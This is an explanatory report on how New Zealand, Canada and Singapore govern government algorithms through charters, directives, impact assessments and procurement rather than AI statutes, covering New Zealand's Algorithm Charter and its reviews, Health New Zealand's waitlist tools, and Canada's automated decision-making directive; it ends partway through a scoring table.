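# How small states without AI statutes govern government algorithms through charters and procurement

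## Governments that buy AI and have no AI law

Government agencies use algorithms to sort visa applications, look for errors in tax returns and pick out benefit claims for review. In the past few years, many officials have also begun to use tools built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The European Union regulates both through an AI statute (legislation whose main subject is AI), the AI Act of 2024. Most countries have no such law. Their governments control their own algorithms through means such as published principles, internal orders to departments, scored risk questionnaires, clauses in contracts with suppliers, and guidance from privacy regulators. New Zealand, Canada and Singapore have worked this way for years. Canada issued a directive to federal departments in 2019, Singapore published its first model framework for companies in the same year, and New Zealand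 agencies began signing an Algorithm Charter in 2020.

New Zealand, with about 5.3 million people, and Singapore, with about 6.1 million, are small states. Canada, with about 41 million, is a mid-sized country and a member of the G7, but it belongs with them here because its federal government also buys much of its AI from foreign suppliers. "Small" here describes a government's position as a buyer. An agency that buys a finished product did not choose the training data, cannot easily inspect the model, and accounts for too little of the supplier's revenue to demand a redesign. The supplier may not know everything about the product either. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, notes in *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* that a single tool can combine the work of many organisations, each with a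 limited view of what the others did. The three governments depend on foreign suppliers to different degrees. Canada has its own AI developers and a national strategy, launched in June 2026, that aims to build more domestic capacity. Singapore's government employs engineers who build tools in-house, often on top of foreign models.

### A benefit office and its ranking software

Suppose a welfare department receives 10,000 applications for a housing benefit and has staff to check 500 of them closely. It buys software that scores each application for the chance that it contains an error, and officials check the 500 with the highest scores. If 200 applications contain errors, a random check of 500 would find about 10 of them. Software that found 100 would be a great improvement, but 400 applicants whose papers were in order would still face extra questions and, probably, a late payment.

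The software is an automated decision system, meaning technology that assists or replaces a human official's judgment in making a decision. The administrative decision is the grant, refusal or suspension of a payment, meaning an official decision that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Because the definition of an automated decision system includes technology that only assists, a department would have difficulty arguing that a ranking tool falls outside rules on automated decisions, even if an official always has the last word. Including such tools is justified because the ranking determines whose payment an official holds up.

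Human review is a requirement that an official check or make the decision that a system informs. In the benefit office, an official who reads the application, asks for a missing payslip and is free to disregard the score meets this requirement, but on paper so does one who sees only a score of 92 and clicks "hold payment". Nobody looks at the 9,500 applications with lower scores, so reviewing the flagged cases cannot reveal the errors that the software missed.

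Before the department switches the system on, it may have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire on a system's risks and safeguards. Canada's assessment assigns an impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact), which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. New Zealand has its own assessment. A privacy impact assessment is narrower and reviews how a project handles personal information. For the ranking tool, it would cover whether the department may reuse tax records to calculate scores and how long it keeps the records. If the department had collected and stored people's data properly, the assessment would not cover whether the software sends single parents for checking twice as often as couples.

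An AI register is a public list of the AI systems that a government uses or is developing. It would let an applicant or a journalist find out that the ranking tool exists. If the department refused an application unfairly, the applicant could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, fair and reasonable.

All of this vocabulary assumes a system with one job. The same department might instead give its staff a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, which is built on a large language model and used for many tasks. One official might use it to tidy up a letter, and another to summarise an applicant's file and suggest whether to approve it. Or the department might deploy an AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps by itself using other software. An agent could open an application, query the tax database, compare incomes and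 draft the refusal. In either case, the department would have no obvious answer if an assessment form required it to name "the decision" the system supports.

### Why none of the three has an AI statute

Canada came closest to passing an AI law. In June 2022 its government introduced Bill C-27, a package of three proposed laws that included the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have put duties on organisations that design or deploy "high-impact" AI systems. According to *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers at the Canadian firm INQ Law, the AI provisions were the most contested part of the package. The bill died on 6 January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and cancels unfinished bills (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026). Arnold and colleagues instead say it died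 when Parliament was dissolved before that spring's election, but prorogation had already ended it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this left Canada without broad federal regulation of AI.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have done little for people applying for federal benefits, because it exempted federal government institutions. If it had passed, a federal department that ranked applications would still have been subject to the government's internal 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

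The successor bill has a similar gap. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, tabled Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. It would replace the privacy rules for business and, according to Arnold and colleagues, deliberately leaves out AI. But an organisation that uses an automated system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone would have to explain the result on request. A risk score is a prediction, so the clause seems to fit the ranking tool. However, the duties fall on private-sector organisations, as Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) makes clear. The welfare department would therefore not have to explain its rankings, at least under this bill, though a lender that ranked loan applications would. The older Privacy Act, which does cover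 federal departments, is under a separate review.

C-36 is not yet law. In the summer of 2026, the bill's official record, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), listed it at second reading in the House of Commons, where members debate a bill's principle, but no debate had been held. The bill was still pending when Parliament returned in September. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, on 26 October, the University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2026) counted privacy reform among the digital measures under debate.

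Another Canadian bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is mainly about online safety, though it is sometimes mistaken for an AI law. It would impose a duty to act responsibly on technology companies, including those behind AI chatbots, and require protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, as The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported. A parliamentary committee was holding hearings on it at the start of December. Geist, who testified there, objected in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* to how much the bill leaves to later regulations. The government is also consulting the public on AI transparency, including ways to track serious incidents and the activity of AI agents, but ISED's consultation paper does not commit it to legislation.

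Some Canadian provinces have gone further than the federal government, which has no AI statute. A 2024 Ontario act lets the province set requirements for AI in public bodies, though Arnold and colleagues report that much of the detail depends on regulations Ontario has yet to publish. Alberta's privacy law for public bodies has provisions on automated decisions. A benefit applicant's protection can therefore depend on which government pays the benefit.

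No New Zealand government has put a general AI bill before Parliament. The centre-right coalition that took office in 2023, led by the National Party, relied on existing law and encouraged agencies and businesses to adopt AI. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the opposition Labour Party criticised National's "self-described 'light-touch' approach" and accused the government of pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs. Labour's alternative, announced on 9 September 2026, was an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department, a senior minister responsible for AI, and an online safety regulator with a wider mandate than National had proposed. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) adds that the public service would receive "clear expectations" on human oversight, accountability and privacy. Labour also promised to look for gaps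 in the law and to ban non-consensual deepfake pornography. It did not list a general AI act among its commitments, and the expectations for the public service could take the form of another charter or a set of instructions, so a Labour victory would not necessarily have led to an AI statute.

In the final count of New Zealand's November election, released on 27 November, the National-led coalition won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (Inquisitr, *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority*, 2026). The centrist Opportunity Party won seven and held the balance. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had ruled out working with Opportunity during the campaign, but he stayed on as caretaker and opened talks with it. Another election remained possible, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026), and Oliver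 (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. Until one forms, neither side can carry out an AI policy that needs new law.

Singapore is the clearest case of a government choosing not to pass an AI law. The governing People's Action Party has a large enough majority in parliament to pass one, but it prefers voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes this approach as pragmatic and centred on use cases. The government published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, a version for generative AI in May 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. Finance and healthcare have their own guidelines. The government calls the framework for agents a living document and invites companies to send in corrections and case studies, which is easier to do with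 guidance than with an act. These frameworks are aimed at organisations in general, and a ministry that runs a ranking tool is also subject to the government's internal rules.

### The law that binds agencies anyway

General law still constrains the benefit office where there is no AI statute. In all three countries, courts can review an agency's decision under administrative law, whether or not software contributed to it. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 guarantees natural justice, its Human Rights Act 1993 prohibits discrimination, its Privacy Act 2020 governs personal information, and its Official Information Act 1982 entitles people to ask an agency for information and for the reasons behind a decision about them. Canada's federal departments must comply with the Privacy Act, the Canadian Human Rights Act and the Access to Information Act. Singapore's constitution guarantees equality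 before the law, but the country has no general human rights statute and no freedom of information act. Its Personal Data Protection Act exempts public agencies, which handle personal data under a separate public-sector act and internal rules. An applicant who suspected the ranking tool of bias would therefore have a legal right to request documents in New Zealand and Canada, but not in Singapore.

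### Instruments by legal force

Governments have supplemented the general law with instruments ranging from advice to binding rules. The table lists the types of instrument from weakest to strongest, with one example of each.

| Instrument | Example | Who has to follow it | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Canada's Treasury Board guidance on generative AI | Nobody, strictly; federal institutions are its audience | Embarrassment, or questions from a manager |
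| Signed charter | New Zealand's Algorithm Charter | Agencies that chose to sign | Public criticism |
| Mandatory internal directive | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments within its scope | The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages government, can demand corrections |
| Contract term | A clause that lets an agency test a supplier's software | The supplier | The agency can withhold payment, end the contract or sue |
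| Binding code under a general statute | New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which the Privacy Commissioner issued under the Privacy Act | Public agencies and companies that use software to recognise or classify people by face, voice or similar traits | A person can complain to the Commissioner, and a tribunal can award damages |

Guidance and charters are soft law, meaning that no court directly enforces them. Canada's directive is harder to classify because departments must obey it, but it is not an act of parliament, and they answer to the Treasury Board for complying. If the welfare department ranks an applicant without completing the required assessment and then refuses the application, the applicant cannot sue to enforce the directive, but a court reviewing the refusal may take the lapse into account.

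A more legally binding rule does not always help the applicant more. A court will enforce a contract term, but ordinarily only for the parties who signed it, the department and its supplier. If the supplier blocks an audit of the ranking software, the department can act, but the person whose payment is three weeks late cannot, and may never learn that the audit clause exists. New Zealand's biometric code lets individuals complain, but it would cover the ranking software only if the software analysed something like applicants' faces or voices.

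The instruments also depend on one another. Canada's directive requires departments to secure a right to access and test the software they buy, but a department has that right against a supplier only if the contract includes it. Similarly, Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends that organisations use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. Those responsibilities become enforceable against a supplier only once it signs.

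Instruments that need no vote in parliament are quick to make and easy to revise. The Canadian directive remained in place through the failure of Bill C-27 and an election because the Treasury Board had issued it on its own authority. A later Treasury Board could also weaken or withdraw it without a vote in parliament.

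## New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

The Algorithm Charter grew out of a 2018 stocktake of the algorithms New Zealand's agencies were using. Officials proposed the stocktake to ministers that May in a briefing, data.govt.nz's *Review of Government Algorithms*, which said that many agencies already relied on data modelling to help make decisions. Two ministers announced it on 23 May in the New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018). Fourteen agencies answered a standard set of questions in June and July, and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, summarised the answers in October.

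Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018) sorted algorithms into three kinds. Operational algorithms, such as software that triages visa applications or estimates an offender's risk of reconviction, produce or materially inform decisions that significantly affect people. Algorithms for policy and research, such as population projections, do not directly affect anyone's case. Business rules are simple instructions that people write, such as a formula that calculates weekly pay from hours and rates. Stats NZ concentrated on operational algorithms and concluded that officials still reviewed and made almost all significant decisions, but that agencies could explain more plainly how algorithms informed them. The agencies had described their own systems, and nobody tested whether the descriptions were right. James Maclaurin of the University of Otago said in Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government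 a great start* that a list is very different from an audit.

The government first put a ten-point draft of the charter out for public consultation, as Hunt reported in *New Zealand launches draft algorithm charter for government agencies*. The draft would have applied only to operational algorithms as the stocktake defined them, according to the government's data website, data.govt.nz (2020). The final text, published in July 2020, had six commitments and did not define "algorithm".

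*New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reports 21 signatories at the launch. There were 27 by December 2021, and the official list, on data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, had 29 in June 2026. The signatories include the police, the defence force, the tax department and the welfare ministry. Of the 14 agencies in the 2018 stocktake, only the New Zealand Customs Service is not on the list.

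### From risk rating to commitments

Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) does not give a technical definition of an algorithm, because a very simple formula can do as much good or harm as a neural network, depending on what an agency uses it for. Without a definition, the charter could apply to every automated rule in government, which Stats NZ thought would make compliance impossible. The charter therefore uses a risk matrix to determine which algorithms it covers.

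The agency fills in the matrix itself, in two steps. It first judges how likely an unintended bad outcome is in standard operations: improbable, occasional or probable. It then judges the impact as low, moderate or high, according to how many people the decisions reach and how severe the effects are. The two judgments together give a risk rating, which determines how strongly the charter applies:

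| Risk rating | Application of the charter |
|---|---|
| Low | It *could* apply |
| Moderate | It *should* apply |
| High | It *must* apply |

The ranking software in the benefit office shows how much room the charter's risk matrix leaves for interpretation. Of the 500 applicants it flags, 400 have made no error but still face a delay, so an unintended bad outcome is plainly probable. The impact is harder to rate. A low impact is isolated "and/or" not serious, and a high impact is widespread "and/or" serious. An agency might call a delay that affects 400 people out of 10,000 isolated, but it is serious for a family that cannot pay the rent. Read literally, the wording allows the same tool to be rated low or high impact. The charter also refers to "high or critical risk", although the matrix has no critical rating.

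Once an agency has its rating, it applies six commitments. The *transparency* commitment is to explain how algorithms inform its decisions, for instance by documenting them in plain English. The *partnership* commitment is to bring a te ao Māori perspective (a Māori view of the world) to how it designs and runs algorithms, in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The *people* commitment is to consult people affected by an algorithm. The *data* commitment is to understand the data's limitations and manage bias. The *privacy, ethics and human rights* commitment is to have algorithms peer reviewed regularly and to act on the findings, though the charter does not specify how often reviews should happen or who is qualified to do them.

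The sixth commitment, *human oversight*, requires a signatory to provide a contact for public inquiries and a channel for challenging decisions, and to explain the role humans play. It does not require an official to check a decision before it takes effect, so an agency with a fully automated system could meet all three requirements if it explained that no human was involved. This makes the commitment a weaker safeguard than human review, because someone whose benefit was stopped could challenge the decision only after losing the payment.

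The charter also leaves out Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about and from them, because the issue is complex and needs separate consideration. Agencies would soon struggle to act on the partnership commitment without this principle.

### Two hospital waiting lists

Health New Zealand, which runs the public hospitals, produced one of the fullest public attempts to apply the charter to a working system. In June 2023 its chief executive commissioned a review of two tools that reorder waiting lists for planned surgery. The review panel's report, *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care*, is dated March 2024.

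Staff in Auckland built the first waiting-list tool during the pandemic, when they saw delays worsening for Māori and Pacific patients. Northland later adopted it for two specialties, and the Southern district built its own. With both tools, a clinician first puts the patient in a priority category, and the software then scores everyone on the list. Booking staff can use the resulting ranking to decide whom to call next, and clinicians can override it. The Auckland tool combines clinical priority and specialty with days waited, ethnic group, the deprivation of the patient's area and whether the patient lives outside the city. In October 2023 it covered about 33,500 patients on treatment lists and about 60,000 waiting for a first specialist appointment.

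The Southern tool has a simpler formula:

| Component | Points | Intended share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 0.4 × (days waited ÷ target days), where the target is 28 days for urgent cases, 56 for semi-urgent and 112 for routine | 40% |
| Deprivation of home area | 0.3 × decile, from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most deprived) | 30% |
| Recent emergency department visits, or a rural address | Up to 2 | 20% |
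| Ethnic group | 1 if Māori or Pacific | 10% |

The shares did not match what the designers intended. A routine patient gains 0.4 points for every 112 days on the list, or about 1.3 points a year. Living in the most deprived tenth of areas adds 3 points from the first day, against 0.3 in the least deprived tenth. That 2.7-point gap equals 756 days of waiting, so a routine patient from the most deprived areas who joined today would rank above an otherwise identical patient from the least deprived areas who had waited two years. The panel found that deprivation could outweigh a year's wait for patients in the poorer half of areas, and concluded that the district had not implemented the tool as it intended. The effect was probably smaller in practice than the formula implies, because staff could ignore the ranking, though the district could not say how often they did.

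The panel also found that neither team had derived its weights from local data on who waited longest. Staff in the Southern district chose theirs after showing clinicians how different weights would reorder the list. The panel could not establish whether either tool had reduced inequity, because the hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time and nobody had planned how to measure the tools' effect. It found no evidence of harm, but hospitals do not routinely record any harm to people on waiting lists other than the length of their wait.

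The panel took expert advice on how the charter would apply and found its risk categories broad and poorly defined. Because it did not know whether the tools worked or did harm, it could not determine the likelihood or impact of a bad outcome for the charter's matrix. It still thought the exercise helped its technical assessment. An agency that has never measured a tool's effects will have the same problem, and if it rates a bad outcome "improbable", that may mean only that it has not checked for harm.

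The six commitments fit the case better than the matrix does. On transparency, the developers had documented so little that the panel needed meetings and repeated requests to establish how the tools worked. Some people interviewed about the Auckland tool's governance could not fully describe how it operated. Critics told the panel that the teams had consulted too few Māori and Pacific experts and no patients. The data commitment would have prompted questions about where the weights came from. Clinicians could override the order, which gave some human control, but surgeons accounted for only 6 of the 292 recorded views of the tool in the Southern district over three months.

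It is unclear whether the charter bound Health New Zealand, because the agency's own documents disagree on whether it signed. *Appendix 8* (2024), part of the same evaluation, describes the agency as a non-signatory and the Ministry of Health as the signatory for the health sector. *Algorithm use at Te Whatu Ora*, on the agency's website, lists it among the original signatories. The appendix appears to be right, because the official list includes the ministry but not the agency, which did not exist until 2022. On its website, the agency also rates its triage and prioritisation tools as low risk because clinicians remain responsible for the decisions. By that reasoning, almost any tool that advises a human is low risk, including the ranking software in the benefit office.

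The panel judged adjustments of this kind legally and ethically justifiable, and recommended that the hospitals keep the tools, with conditions, until something better replaced them. Health New Zealand refused, telling RNZ that the tools needed a fundamental rethink (*Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists*, 2024). The health minister, Shane Reti, who had criticised the use of ethnicity while in opposition, supported the decision. The scrutiny had begun with a radio station's report that some surgeons objected to the ethnicity factor, not with any step in the charter.

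### The first-year review

The charter was due for review after twelve months. Stats NZ hired the consultancy Taylor Fry, which delivered its *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* on 20 December 2021. The firm held 25 interviews, 15 with officials from 14 agencies and 10 with outside specialists. It chose the agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms. It also sent questionnaires to other agencies, both signatories and non-signatories, and read published and internal documents.

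Stats NZ's terms of reference excluded the charter's text, its voluntary nature, and its limitation to the public sector. They also excluded outcomes and value for money, because a year was too short to judge results. These limits meant the reviewers could examine how agencies were implementing the charter, but not whether it had made any decision fairer. The findings come mostly from interviews with officials and experts, and do not include tests of any algorithm.

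Support for the charter was almost universal. Officials said it helped them manage public perception and gave data teams a way to raise concerns with senior managers early. Some agencies had begun asking suppliers harder questions about how their models worked, or had chosen a simpler, less accurate model because staff could understand it. The Ministry of Justice published a list of its operational algorithms with the purpose and risk rating of each, and the police commissioned and released a stocktake of theirs. Taylor Fry cautioned that agencies might have made some of these changes anyway, because other data-ethics frameworks were appearing at the same time.

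Agencies made most of their progress in listing algorithms and rating their risk. Few had moved on to specific algorithms, where they would have to measure bias or decide how much to tolerate, and several lacked the expertise. Agencies understood that they should consult Māori but often did not know what else partnership required. They all sent requests to the same small group of Māori data experts, often for unpaid work.

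Because the charter did not define "algorithm", officials could not tell whether it covered models that guide funding policy, tools that save time without informing a decision, or business rules. Some agencies had hundreds of processes to go through. Taylor Fry still advised against adding a definition, because one might exclude algorithms by accident, and suggested adding examples of what the charter did and did not cover. This advice is defensible because an agency that wanted to avoid the charter could exploit a precise definition more easily than a vague one, at least if somebody was checking.

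Agencies worried about the risk matrix because nobody checked how it was used. Some thought it was too easy to game, since the agency that wanted to use an algorithm also rated its risk. When agencies shared case studies, some thought the responsible agency had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm, though this could reflect honest disagreement over the vague categories rather than gaming. Other agencies had replaced the matrix with their own tools. Some specialists pointed out that it covered only effects on people, so it would not account for a conservation algorithm that harmed wildlife.

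Most non-signatories told the reviewers that they made no meaningful use of algorithms, and a few had never heard of the charter. One agency, which Taylor Fry did not name, was a sophisticated user of algorithms and understood why the charter mattered, but had not signed because it doubted that it had the resources to comply. Taylor Fry thought that the agency had misread some commitments and overestimated the effort, though the agency was better placed than most to estimate it. Most signatories that found the charter easy to comply with had not yet reached its more demanding parts.

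### A light instrument or an overseer

Agencies interviewed by Taylor Fry argued for a light charter partly because they use algorithms differently. Some decide individual cases and others only publish statistics, so each needs to tailor the commitments. They also argued that, because signing is voluntary, a heavier burden might drive agencies away. This worry is real, since one sophisticated user of algorithms did not sign. The light charter had led agencies to publish lists of algorithms that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and no agency reported that the charter had stifled innovation.

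The outside specialists mostly supported the charter too, but wanted somebody to oversee it. Stats NZ had written the charter but had no formal role in checking compliance, so each agency interpreted the commitments alone. People could take privacy complaints to the Privacy Commissioner, but had no obvious body to complain to if they believed an agency had misapplied the charter's commitments. One specialist criticised the charter more sharply for its vague wording and lack of accountability. Some proposed compliance audits modelled on those of Archives New Zealand, the national records agency, which examines agencies' record-keeping every five years. Agencies must take part in those audits, but the proposed ones would not have required them to act on the findings.

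The two camps were closer than this suggests. Many agencies also wanted an oversight body, chiefly for advice, and most thought the charter could move slowly towards more detailed enforcement. The harder disagreement is over what an overseer could do to an agency that ignored it. An agency facing an awkward audit could withdraw from a voluntary charter, unless ministers made participation compulsory. Taylor Fry did not resolve this because the charter's voluntary status was out of scope. It scored each of its suggestions from 1 to 5 for importance and for ease. The oversight body got 4 for importance and the audits 3, and they were the only suggestions to get 1 for ease.

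The evidence supports the specialists' point that more guidance does not stop an agency from rating its own system too leniently. The strongest complaints in the review, about gaming and inconsistent ratings, came from officials who had seen other agencies' work. Beyond that, the review cannot show that audits would have been worth their cost.

### What became of the advice

The government published the review in September 2022, about nine months after Taylor Fry finished it. *Lessons learned one year on* (Stoner, 2022), an article by one of the reviewers, stressed the strong support for the charter. RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported that officials had no action plan for the findings. A briefing to the minister of statistics had noted broad backing for the charter but a lack of resources to make the changes it called for.

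That December, New Zealand included the charter in its plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments commit to specific steps towards openness and independent reviewers assess them. Stats NZ promised to set up a network for sharing good practice, to choose the review's most important recommendations and plan how to carry them out, and to provide tools and guidance by the end of 2024. The reviewers rated the commitment's ambition low and its early results moderate, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*.

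The main product was an algorithmic impact assessment toolkit, which Stats NZ released in December 2023, a year before that deadline. The *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* on data.govt.nz describes the toolkit's four parts. An agency starts with a short threshold assessment to find out whether a system needs the full process. If it does, staff complete a detailed questionnaire, using the guide's explanations and case studies. They then write a report on the main risks and the controls for each, which managers can use when deciding whether to go ahead.

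The threshold assessment dealt with the confusion over scope. It covers algorithms that have a "material impact", a test similar to the 2018 stocktake's category of operational algorithms, which the final charter had dropped. The benefit office's ranking tool would presumably be covered because it affects when people are paid, while a program that sorts the office's incoming mail would not. The toolkit also requires staff to write down their reasons, where the matrix let them tick a box, but the same people still fill in the form.

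Two years later, in *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (16 March 2026), Bocacao, Knott and Lensen at Victoria University of Wellington sorted the review's advice into seven groups and looked for public evidence of progress on each. The government did not commission the study, but the lead author, Johniel Bocacao, works for the Accident Compensation Corporation, the state accident insurer, which has signed the charter. The results table is dated January 2025, probably a slip for 2026, since the team searched agencies' websites in December 2025.

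| Taylor Fry's advice | Bocacao and colleagues' verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better risk assessment and clearer guidance on scope | Done | The December 2023 toolkit |
| A network for sharing practice | Done | It meets quarterly, with no public update since September 2023 |
| Guidance on partnership with Māori | Some progress, mainly by others | Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, wrote its own AI governance model and called for an urgent overhaul of the charter |
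| Technical resources on bias and human oversight | Some progress, mainly by others | The Ministry of Social Development has a detailed guide for traditional machine learning; nothing equivalent exists for generative AI |
| New ways to involve citizens and measure trust | No public progress | The government shelved a relevant report and dissolved the council that wrote it |
| An oversight body | No public progress | An expert panel on AI exists but has no oversight powers |
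| An annual register of algorithms | No public progress | Officials have promised a central AI register by 2027 |

The ministry's guide dates from October 2021, two months before the review, so even that progress owes little to Taylor Fry's advice. The table does not list the audits separately. Grouping the recommendations differently would change the count, and the count would miss any work that agencies kept internal. It is still fairly clear that the government completed the recommendations that helped agencies assess themselves, but not those that would have let outsiders see or check the results. No agency had published a completed assessment from the toolkit, so it is hard to know whether the toolkit improved practice.

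Bocacao's *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a web version of the same study's chapter on the charter, compares this with Canada's record. The Canadian government completed four reviews of its directive on automated decisions over roughly the same years, while the wording of New Zealand's six commitments has not changed since 2020. In June 2026 the official page still described Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on Taylor Fry's findings. Bocacao credits the charter with a broader aim than Canada's directive, especially in its commitments to affected communities and to Māori. However, the charter does not define what counts as a good enough explanation or a qualified reviewer.

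### The Public Service AI Framework

By 2025 the government's attention had shifted from algorithms in general to AI. That year the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads on information technology across the public service, issued the *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* on digital.govt.nz to help agencies adopt AI responsibly. The framework sets out a vision of a public service that models good practice in AI, with a work programme covering governance, guardrails, capability, innovation, social licence and global voice. The charter, by contrast, is a set of promises by individual agencies about systems they may already have had for years.

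The framework did not replace the charter, and the two overlap. A machine-learning model that scores benefit applications falls under both because it is an algorithm and also AI, while a hand-written formula that does the same job falls under the charter alone. Stats NZ leads on the charter, and different officials look after the framework. Bocacao and colleagues found that each set of guidance leaves out useful material from the other, so agencies have to work out for themselves how to combine them. The Chief Digital Officer has also promised a model and toolkit for AI assurance by 2027, which could overlap with the 2023 impact assessment toolkit unless somebody merges them. One sign of coordination is that Frith Tweedie, who wrote the 2023 toolkit, has joined the Chief Digital Officer's expert panel.

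The newer guidance is split as well. Bocacao's *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework* compares the government's advice on responsible AI for businesses with its advice for public servants. The business version explains that poor training data causes unfair results. For example, a face recognition model for New Zealand would probably work better if its developers trained it on images representative of the population. The public service version relies on procedures to control bias and puts much less emphasis on data, so an official buying such a model would find the business version more useful.

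Bocacao and colleagues want the government to put all technical guidance on algorithms and AI into one manual, modelled on its information security manual, and to merge the charter's broader values into an existing policy on the respectful use of people's data. They do not ask for a new statute to govern the government's own AI. They argue that the right to reasons under the Official Information Act already forbids agencies to leave decisions about people to a system whose decisions cannot be explained. On this argument, the charter's transparency commitment, which signatories accepted voluntarily, would have a legal basis.

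## Canada's directive and its scored impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, unlike New Zealand's voluntary charter, is mandatory for federal departments. It uses a questionnaire of 106 questions where the charter uses a risk matrix. The answers add up to a score that determines the system's impact level and therefore the safeguards the department must adopt.

The directive began with a white paper that Michael Karlin, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, published in the summer of 2017. It set out seven principles for the government's use of AI. According to *Directive*, by the lawyer Nour Mabkhout (2026), the government asked Karlin that October to write a directive. Karlin worked on it openly with experts from several countries and disciplines, and the questionnaire came out of the same project. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019,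 and departments had to comply from 1 April 2020.

### Which systems it covers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five tests that a system must meet for the directive to apply. A federal department must use the system. The department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020. The system must contribute to an administrative decision, such as granting a benefit, approving a drug or hiring a public servant. It must replace or assist a person's judgment. It must also be in production, meaning that its output affects real people, which can be true even of a small pilot.

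Even software that only gives an official a score, a summary or a recommendation contributes to a decision, so the directive covers it. The guide lists tools that score a client or estimate the probability of fraud, which confirms that the benefit office's ranking software is covered. The directive is also not limited to AI, so it applies to rules that staff wrote by hand if those rules replace human judgment.

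The guide's examples show where the boundary runs:

| Inside the directive | Outside the directive |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria that a machine defined | Sorting applications by age or province, under rules in legislation |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an official | A chatbot that directs a member of the public to government websites |
| A summary of an applicant's details for the official who decides eligibility | A summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues |
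| Software that picks job candidates for interview | A spam filter |

Taylor Fry had suggested similar examples for New Zealand's charter. A program that rejects everyone under 18 because a regulation sets that age is out of scope, since it requires no judgment.

The directive covers about 97 federal bodies, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, whose own act exempts it. Software that scores tax returns for the agency is therefore not covered. The directive applies to the Department of National Defence but not to the Canadian Armed Forces. A separate Treasury Board policy exempts national security systems. The guide recommends, but does not require, that departments follow as many of the directive's requirements as they can for these systems. According to the guide, departments can sometimes publish an assessment without revealing anything sensitive.

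Research and experiments are exempt so that the rules do not discourage them. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them, for instance by upgrading their analytical capabilities or using them on a different group of applicants. Security patches, routine retraining and a move to cloud servers do not count as significant changes. A department therefore never has to assess a 2018 scoring tool that it leaves unchanged, which gives it a small reason not to change old software.

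### From concept to launch

The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description of the questionnaire, and its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* give the order of work:

1. Before it builds or buys anything, the department consults its lawyers.
2. At the start of the design phase, the project team completes the questionnaire for the first time. The result tells the team which safeguards to plan for.
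3. The team tests the data and the model for bias and carries out privacy and security assessments. From level II, it also completes a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a project affects different groups of people.
4. From level II, one or more experts review the system, the questionnaire and the supporting documents. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.
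5. Shortly before launch, the team completes the questionnaire again, this time for the system it actually built. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approves the result, and the department publishes it in English and French on the government's open data portal, along with the expert review or a summary.
6. Once the system is running, the department monitors its results, and repeats the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

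Officials can see the impact level change as a project develops, but outsiders see only the final version of the assessment. If the first assessment gave level III and the second gave level II, a reader of the portal would not learn which answers had changed. Departments had published 32 assessments when Mabkhout counted them in 2026.

### How the score works

Sixty-five of the questions concern risk and are worth up to 169 points in total. The other 41 concern mitigation, meaning the safeguards in place, and are worth up to 77. The last column of the table gives invented scores for the benefit office's ranking software.

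| Area | Questions | Maximum | Ranking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: the reasons for automating, and whom the programme serves | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System: what it can do, and who developed it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm: whether it can show how it reached a result, and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision: what kind of decision, in which line of business | 1 | 8 | 2 |
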